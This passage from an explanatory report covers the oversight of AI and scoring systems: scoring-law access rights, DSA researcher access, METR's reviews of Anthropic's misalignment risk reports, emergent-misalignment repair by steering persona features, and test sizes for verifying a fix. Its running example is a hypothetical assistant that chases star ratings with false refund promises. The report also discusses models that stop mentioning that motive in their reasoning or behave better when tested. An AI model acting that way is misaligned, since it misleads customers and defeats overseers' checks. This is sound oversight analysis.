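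### Germany's new scoring law

German legislators went further than the judges. A new section of the Federal Data Protection Act, § 37a, took effect on 20 November 2026. It lets companies base automated decisions on scores only if the scores do not use certain data, including age, sex, name, home address, bank account payments and data from social networks. Anyone who creates such a score must provide certain details on request, and the wording makes no exception for trade secrets. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the text and the committee's reasons.

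| What a person can ask for | GDPR, as the Federal Court of Justice reads it | § 37a |
|---|---|---|
| Her data and how they were used | Yes | Yes, with the criteria |
| The weighting | How the types of data count against each other | The same, and the weights of the most influential criteria |
| The formula | No | Not on the list |
| How reliable the score is | No | Yes |
| An explanation before anyone has refused her | No | Unclear |

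The last row is unclear. Although § 37a does not mention a refusal, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a joint position of the German data protection authorities, says that the section applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22. A person whose score nobody has used yet may therefore still have no claim.

The duty to disclose how reliable a score is could be the most useful part for overseers. The committee suggests giving a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a credit score separates people who pay from people who don't, on a scale from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. An overseer could ask for a similar measure with every explanation of a learned objective, such as the percentage of new cases the explanation predicts correctly. That percentage would have to appear with each explanation,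 55% for the 30-day rule and 85% for its rival.

However, a claimant who merely copies the wording of § 37a into her claim may be told to be more specific. The legislators used two phrases that the Federal Court of Justice had found too vague to enforce in the Dresden order: the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and the score's "Aussagekraft" (roughly, its informative value).

SCHUFA might also cite paragraph 75 of the CJEU judgment against the section. That paragraph stops Austria from deciding in advance that secrecy outweighs disclosure, and it might also stop Germany from deciding the opposite. But Germany probably can decide in advance to require disclosure, because Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR lets a member state permit automated decisions only with suitable safeguards, and disclosure is one of them. No court has yet ruled on this.

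Finally, companies must wait a year before deleting the information needed for these answers. According to the committee, businesses regarded this as the only substantial change, because some had been deleting the data much sooner. A year is short for a dispute like CK's, in which more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the CJEU's. An overseer should order a developer to preserve its records as soon as a problem appears, before arguing about who may read them.

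### Access under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission or the responsible national regulator can require a very large platform to provide data needed to check its compliance, whether or not anyone in particular has been harmed. They can also require it to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, including its recommender system. Regulators must take trade secrets into account, but a platform cannot refuse simply because it has them. In January 2025, for example, the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it.

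Researchers can also obtain unpublished data if a national regulator vets them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or children, or the platform's measures against those risks. They must publish their results free of charge.

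A platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would create a serious security weakness or endanger confidential information such as trade secrets. It must object by asking to amend the researchers' access and proposing another way to provide it. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. So a platform that will not send its data to a university might have to let the researchers analyse the data on a secure server.

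This is a good model for AI overseers because the party that wants secrecy must propose an alternative. But the detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect only in October 2025, three years after the DSA became law.

In the best-known enforcement case, the Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 for obstructing researchers' access to public data, for the design of its paid blue checkmarks, and for defects in its public archive of advertisements. These matters are simpler than a serious claim of trade secrecy, so the fine does not show how the Commission would treat one, such as a claim over the weights that X left out of its 2026 code.

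In July 2026 the European Commission accepted a plan from X to fix some of these problems. The Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists faster screening of researchers, free access to public data, and new terms of use that no longer forbid eligible researchers from collecting that data automatically. The last change matters because a contract can stop outsiders from testing a system even when the test involves no secrets. X must also improve its advertising archive and pay for an independent audit of the changes.

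The European Board for Digital Services, through which national regulators advise the Commission, had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit. The Commission clarified several points and approved the plan anyway. X has six months to make the changes before the audit is due, so no one will know until 2027 whether the Board was right.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

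No comparable law gives outsiders access to a developer's records about a language model's learned objective, but some developers give outside reviewers access voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered. Anthropic based this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It published a redacted version of the report and showed the internal version to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

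In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's conclusions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

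Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons for every redaction, since a list of things its monitors had missed would be useful to an attacker. But readers could not have corrected for the missing examples without knowing whether those examples made the monitoring look better or worse.

Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as "relatively lightweight" because they had access only to the report, not to the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

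On 15 October Anthropic announced much broader access for six other METR staff, who could now use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic also supplied them with company hardware and office space, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic can still redact non-public information, and in November it did so extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been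 removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

An overseer investigating a learned objective would probably face the same trade-off, though that assessment did not examine one. The October reviewers had little access and published everything they wanted to, while the November team saw far more but could publish less of what it saw. A reviewer who insisted on publishing all the evidence might be shown much less of it.

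Outside access does not guarantee a thorough review. Some DSA auditors did little more than confirm that a control existed, even though they had a statute to work from. An auditor of a language model could similarly confirm that a company has a procedure for finding hidden objectives without checking whether the procedure would find one.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Companies give three main reasons for keeping such information secret: rivals would copy it, people would game the system, and attackers would exploit it.

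Copying is a real danger when weights or training methods are disclosed. A rival that obtained the weights could run the model at once, and a detailed account of the training could save the rival months of experiments. The danger is much smaller for a statement of what the system has learned, because no competitor could build a better assistant from the sentence "it gives whichever reply is likely to earn the most stars".

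The argument about gaming comes from credit scoring. If people knew that closing a credit card raised their score, some would close one without becoming more likely to repay a loan, and the score would predict repayment less accurately. SCHUFA has itself weakened this argument by moving since the spring of 2026 to a new score with twelve criteria, which it promotes as transparent. Similarly, if the retailer announced that its assistant seeks high ratings, some customers would threaten to give it one star unless they got a refund. But that would work only until the retailer corrected the assistant, so this risk justifies delaying publication more than it justifies permanent secrecy.

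To guard against gaming, overseers should also keep some of their test cases secret from both the developer and the public. A developer that knows the exact test conversations can train its system to pass them, even unintentionally if the conversations end up in its training data.

Security is probably the best of the three reasons. A published account of when a monitor fails would help anyone trying to evade it. That might include a misaligned system that had learned the account from its training data.

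All three are mainly reasons not to publish something. They are much weaker reasons to withhold it from a regulator that is bound to secrecy and does not compete with the developer. The remaining risk is a leak, which becomes more likely with every copy, and a small authority may protect a model's weights less well than the company that made them. The authority can avoid most of that risk by examining the weights on the developer's premises and taking away only its findings.

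A drawback of confidential review is that the public cannot check the reviewer. For years, experts approved SCHUFA's method in private, and German consumers could not check their work. METR's terms are a reasonable compromise. A reviewer should always be free to publish its conclusion, say that the company removed something, and say whether the conclusion depended on the removed material.

### Whether the reviewer can use what it sees

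Access is of little use if the reviewer cannot understand the material. The Vienna court needed an expert to work out what CK should receive, and a credit formula is simple compared with a language model. In AuditBench, investigators sometimes failed to identify the hidden behaviour even when they had output that pointed almost directly to it. A court or a data protection authority would usually have to hire specialists, as Article 72 of the DSA allows the Commission to do. Many people with the right skills work for the developers or used to, so an overseer should ask who has paid them recently.

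Reviewers are often short of time too. The Bundestag committee estimated that people would contest about 20,000 scoring decisions a year under § 37a, and that companies would spend 15 minutes on each, including collecting the data and writing the reply. That may be enough time to notice an incorrect debt, but not to find a pattern across thousands of decisions, and nobody in the process is assigned to look for one. The developer of an AI system may also replace it before an overseer finishes the review.

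The reviewers with the most power are not the ones with the best access to AI developers:

| Reviewer | How it gets secret material | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | By order, for its tasks under the GDPR | Order changes to the processing of personal data, or ban it |
| Court | By order, in a case before it | Order the company to disclose more to the claimant |
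| European Commission under the DSA | By order, from very large platforms and search engines | Fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover |
| Vetted researchers under the DSA | Through a national regulator | Publish their results |
| METR at Anthropic | By agreement with the company | Publish its conclusions |

METR's other November publication shows what the last row means in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement but could not require Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed. Publicity is a weaker sanction than an order to stop, but it still matters to a company that wants people to trust it.

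Combining the two kinds of reviewer would be better. A skilled team with broad access could report in full to a regulator that can restrict the system, and publish a shorter version. The regulator would have to be willing to act on the report, unlike the City of Vienna in CK's case.

### What to request and who should see it

An overseer should first ask for an index of everything the developer holds on the system, including unpublished tests. An index reveals few secrets, and without one the overseer can't tell whether the developer has shared all the results or only the good ones. If the developer withholds an item, it should say which kind of harm it fears from disclosure and offer another way to inspect the item, as platforms must under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

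For the retailer's assistant, the requests might look like this. "Reviewers" are specialists bound to secrecy who report to a body that can restrict the system.

| Requirement | What to request | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the objective | The reward, who gave it and when; searchable training data; internal reports of unexplained behaviour | Reviewers see all of it. The regulator and the public get a plain statement of the objective and how well it predicts new cases. |
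| Predict new behaviour | All test results, including failures; the ability to run new tests on the version that customers use | Reviewers and the regulator see the results. The overseer keeps its unused test cases from the developer. |
| Locate what to change | The training conversations with their ratings; a record of changes between versions; the weights and the tools for examining them | Reviewers read the conversations without customers' names and examine the weights on the developer's premises. The regulator gets their findings. |
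| Verify the change | Saved copies of the old and new versions; results for both on the same cases; evidence that the new version is the one in use | Reviewers repeat the tests. The regulator sees the results, and the public gets the failure rates before and after. |

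## Correcting the system and testing the correction

If a customer complains that the retailer's assistant promised her a refund that never came, an employee can check the payment record, send the money and apologise. That corrects one result, but the assistant may well tell the next customer the same thing. To correct the system, the retailer has to change what the assistant does for everyone, including customers who never complain. EU law has different rules for correcting a result and correcting a system.

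### Human review under Article 22(3)

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives a person affected by an automated decision the right to have it reviewed by a human who can hear her side and change the outcome. It does not oblige the company to change the software that made the decision, even if the reviewer overturns it.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers rated the drivers too low, and had blocked them permanently if the low ratings persisted. The French authority's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which stopped the drivers from earning anything through Uber. The case began in 2020, when 171 French drivers complained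 through a human rights group.

The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) explains that telling a driver his account is closed does not satisfy the GDPR, because he should also learn the logic behind the decision and what it could mean for him. He could then have known in advance that a run of bad ratings might end his income without anyone reviewing them.

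The fine does not require Uber to change how it judges drivers. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, records no order to redesign anything and notes that Uber has stopped the violations. The authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". Uber could meet that demand by having a person check each case before the account is closed, while keeping the same fraud detector and rating threshold. If customers give a driver low ratings because of his accent, a reviewer who sees only his average rating will probably confirm the decision.

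A reviewer who confirms every output may not satisfy the law. In SCHUFA, the CJEU treated a credit score as a decision in itself because the bank drew strongly on it, and the same reasoning could apply to software output that an employee always follows.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute decisions. Even if Uber loses, the drivers will receive nothing from the fine, which came four years after the conduct it punishes.

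### What the Commission wants TikTok to change

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to correct their systems even if nobody has complained. Under Article 34, they must assess the risks their services create, including how the design of their recommender systems affects those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include testing and adapting the recommender systems.

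The European Commission used these articles against TikTok twice in 2026. On 6 February, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as minors' time on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen breaks, and adapt the recommender, though it did not yet say how.

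A second finding on 6 November concerned what the recommender promotes. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more of them, in a "rabbit hole" that can harm vulnerable people. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the changes the Commission has in mind for TikTok, which are to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

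This is much closer to what an overseer of an AI system has to do. The Commission identified what the recommender does (it treats long viewing as interest), found a signal that TikTok can switch off, and asked for tests afterwards. It did this largely from outside. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that an official told reporters the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", although investigators also had internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos. The officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them.

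Stopping the recommender from using viewing time may not be enough. It also learns from likes, so a teenager who likes weight-loss videos could still be shown more and more of them. Testing the change is therefore at least as important as making it.

TikTok's existing evidence would not show whether a change had worked. Its main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is meant to avoid long runs of similar videos that break no rule but may do harm through repetition. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok supported its claim of reduced risk with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide and self-harm. Those figures cannot measure dispersion, which applies to the videos TikTok leaves up. TikTok also reported how many people had used the controls it offers, but that does not show whether their feeds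 changed. A better test would count how many similar videos people receive in a row with and without dispersion.

TikTok may have been able to make that comparison. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which said the company withheld safeguards against repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. A control group is a good way to measure an effect, but it leaves some people unprotected from a harm the company already suspects. The retailer can avoid this by testing its assistant on written conversations instead of real customers.

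Neither TikTok finding was final in November 2026. The company can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the European Board for Digital Services will give its view. If the Commission then confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November one "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

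### What Article 14 of the AI Act expects of a person

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
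- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

An overseer with these powers can reject a result or halt the system, but she cannot use them to change what it has learned. The rest of the Act leaves that to the provider, which must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules. The provider therefore relies on the overseer to notice faults. If she overrides bad results one at a time without reporting them, the provider may never learn that there is a pattern.

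Article 14 also assumes that a person who understands a system will notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested that assumption many times, mostly with simple prediction models.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explaining a model's prediction usually helps people only a little more than giving them the prediction alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, pooled experiments in which people made decisions alone, with a model's advice, or with its advice and an explanation. People did better with explained advice than with no advice, but only slightly better than with unexplained advice. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference on its own.

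Some experiments have found much more. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts doing their real jobs got a model's predictions either alone or with a heatmap marking the parts of an image that had influenced the model. In a manufacturing task, the heatmaps cut the median error rate by a factor of five, probably because workers could look at the marked spot and see whether the product was damaged. An overseer who reads that an assistant's objective is to help customers has nothing comparable to inspect.

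*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), a study of hidden cues, comes closer to her problem. The researchers trained image models to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the category associated with that cue. They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some of these people about possible irrelevant cues.

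The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What people saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap of important pixels | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

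Without a warning, the explanations moved people from recommending the faulty model to being undecided, but no group rejected it. Only people who had both a warning and scores for named concepts rejected the model. To get such a score, someone has to name a concept, such as "tag", and then measure how much the model's predictions depend on it, so the method only helps people who already suspect the tag.

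The heatmaps also raised false alarms, often highlighting the tag in models that did not rely on it. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. Both papers tested image models, so their results may not carry over to language models.

Newer work on language models has found a similar blind spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) took a model's written reasoning about 400 moral scenarios with pictures, added contradictions or invented facts or left something out, and showed the result to people and other models. The models were good at finding the contradictions and invented facts, but neither they nor the people reliably caught the omissions. Omissions were also the most common fault in the reasoning that six models produced unprompted. This is a problem for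 the retailer's safety team, because reasoning that leaves out the star rating contains no false sentence for a reader to catch.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effects of prediction and explanation by revealing them in stages. It found that the kind of support that helps depends on the task, and recommended measuring people's performance and recovery from the model's errors as well as their confidence. The retailer could test its own reviewers by slipping 40 known false promises into 400 conversations, giving half the reviewers the assistant's explanations, and counting how many of the promises each group finds. If the explanations make no difference, the retailer should not rely on them as a safeguard.

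### A repair that began inside the model

Engineers can also look for a fault's cause inside the model and change it there. OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this for an easily visible fault in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Earlier researchers had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security holes, and the model had become malicious in conversations unrelated to code. The OpenAI team got the same effect with bad advice on other subjects. After they trained one model on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

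The team used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after the bad training and picked out 1,000 features that had become more active. They then changed the strength of each feature while the model was running, which researchers call steering:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. A positive α adds the feature and a negative one subtracts it. Ten features had a strong effect on the misbehaviour. The strongest normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the badly trained models. These two results together are good evidence that the feature causes the misbehaviour, because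 a feature that merely accompanied it would probably not control it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four models with public weights. After bad training, these models gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of test questions. Steering reduced the rate to about 1% in the best cases. As a check, the researchers added 50 random features to each of three healthy models, and the additions almost never produced coherent misbehaviour.

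The feature that best causes a fault is not always the best one to remove. In two of the four models, subtracting the features that produced the most misbehaviour when added did not consistently repair it. Engineers who found such a feature and did not test its removal would have had a convincing explanation of the fault but no reliable repair.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler repair that did not require knowing about the toxic persona. They took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on correct code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%.

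So the internal explanation was not necessary for the repair, at least in this case, but was more useful as a warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misbehaviour test. Misbehaviour appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data, so an overseer who watched only the answers would have noticed the problem much later.

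The retraining results also suggest that a narrow repair may not be enough. The model retrained on correct code wrote insecure code less often than the one retrained on health advice. The health advice may have mainly stopped the fault from spreading, while leaving more of the original fault in place. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour was still above normal levels when the retraining ended. If the retailer retrains its assistant on honest replies about refunds, it should therefore also test what the assistant tells people about warranties and delivery dates. The retailer also has to stop rewarding early star ratings, or later training may bring the fault back.

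Tracing a feature to its source is harder than steering it. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. A developer that deleted the stories might therefore have removed the wrong data. An overseer should ask for a test like this before accepting that a set of documents caused a fault.

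Wang and colleagues admit that theirs was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, a grading model could spot it, and they could compare the model just before and after a short period of training. The retailer has the first advantage if customers have complained about false promises, but it may not have the other two.

### Explanations trained to look good

If a developer also tries to repair the explanations by scoring the assistant's written reasoning and training on those scores, the assistant may learn to stop mentioning ratings while still pursuing them. Whoever gives the scores sees only the text, not the process that produced the reply, so the assistant gets the same reward whether it stops pursuing ratings or only stops mentioning them. Leaving out a sentence is probably the easier change to learn.

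People are not good at telling plausible explanations from accurate ones. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave plausible but inaccurate reasons for their own decisions. It also cites studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When one hemisphere started an action, the patients explained it even though the other hemisphere, which handles language, had no access to the real cause. A scorer who rewards plausible reasons may therefore get reasons that are plausible but inaccurate.

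An example shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose an assistant that seeks ratings mentions them in 40% of its reasoning texts, and one that tries to solve problems never does. The safety team reads ten independent texts and finds no mention of ratings. If the assistant sought ratings, the chance of finding none would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A team that initially put the probability that it sought ratings at 10% can therefore lower it to less than 0.1%.

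Now suppose training on how the reasoning looks cuts the mentions from 40% to 2% but changes nothing else, so customers hear the same false promises. An assistant that seeks ratings would then have an 82% chance of producing ten clean texts in a row (0.98¹⁰), and seeing ten clean texts would lower the suspicion only from 10% to about 8%.

The same thing can happen to any measure that a developer trains against, including a feature like the toxic persona. Overseers should ask which signals the developer used in training, and keep at least one good signal out of training to check the result. The developer can still improve explanations without rewarding a pleasing story, for instance by scoring how well the explanations predict the assistant's behaviour in new cases.

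### How many test cases are enough

The best evidence that a correction worked is how the assistant behaves afterward. Suppose the retailer removed the early ratings and retrained the assistant. The engineers write 100 new conversations about stuck refunds in which the payment record plainly shows that no money has gone out. The old assistant promises the money in 38 of them and the new one in none. The correction clearly reduced the failure rate, but the rate could still be above zero, because 100 conversations can easily miss a rare fault.

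If the assistant fails at a rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The value of p is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, or about 3% for 100 cases and 1% for 300. If the retailer has 20,000 conversations about stuck refunds a year, a clean result on 100 cases is compatible with about 600 false promises a year, and a clean result on 300 cases with about 200.

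A few failures raise the limit less than people might expect:

| Fresh cases | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Whether a rate of 1% is low enough depends on the harm. A retailer might accept it for refunds and pay the customers who were misled. The operator of a system that could cause a death would need a much lower rate, and confirming each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many test cases.

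These limits hold only if the test cases resemble the conversations the assistant will have. Suppose a tenth of customers reply "Are you sure?" and the assistant then gives in and promises the money half the time, so that it fails in 5% of all conversations. If the engineers left that reply out of their tests, they could run 300 cases without a failure and report a limit of 1%. The retailer should therefore draw its cases from recent customer messages, and test difficult groups separately with enough cases in each. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would cause the same problem, and a larger sample would not solve it.

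If the person or model grading the replies misses half of the false promises, a clean result on 300 cases supports a limit of about 2% instead of 1%. The retailer can estimate the share missed by giving the grader some replies already known to contain false promises.

The engineers can also mislead themselves by retraining and retesting until a version passes. An assistant that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through a test of 100 cases without a failure. If the engineers train 20 versions with this failure rate and give each a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. They might then release that version in good faith. The overseer should ask how many versions the developer tested, and test the chosen one on new cases that played no part in the choice.

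An assistant that never tells anyone their money is coming will pass every test above, but it will be useless to customers whose refunds are on the way. The tests should therefore include some conversations in which the payment has gone out and the right answer is to say so. They should also include cases that distinguish between rival objectives, such as a stuck refund where the rating is collected a week later, because an assistant may have stopped making one kind of false promise and still be seeking high ratings.
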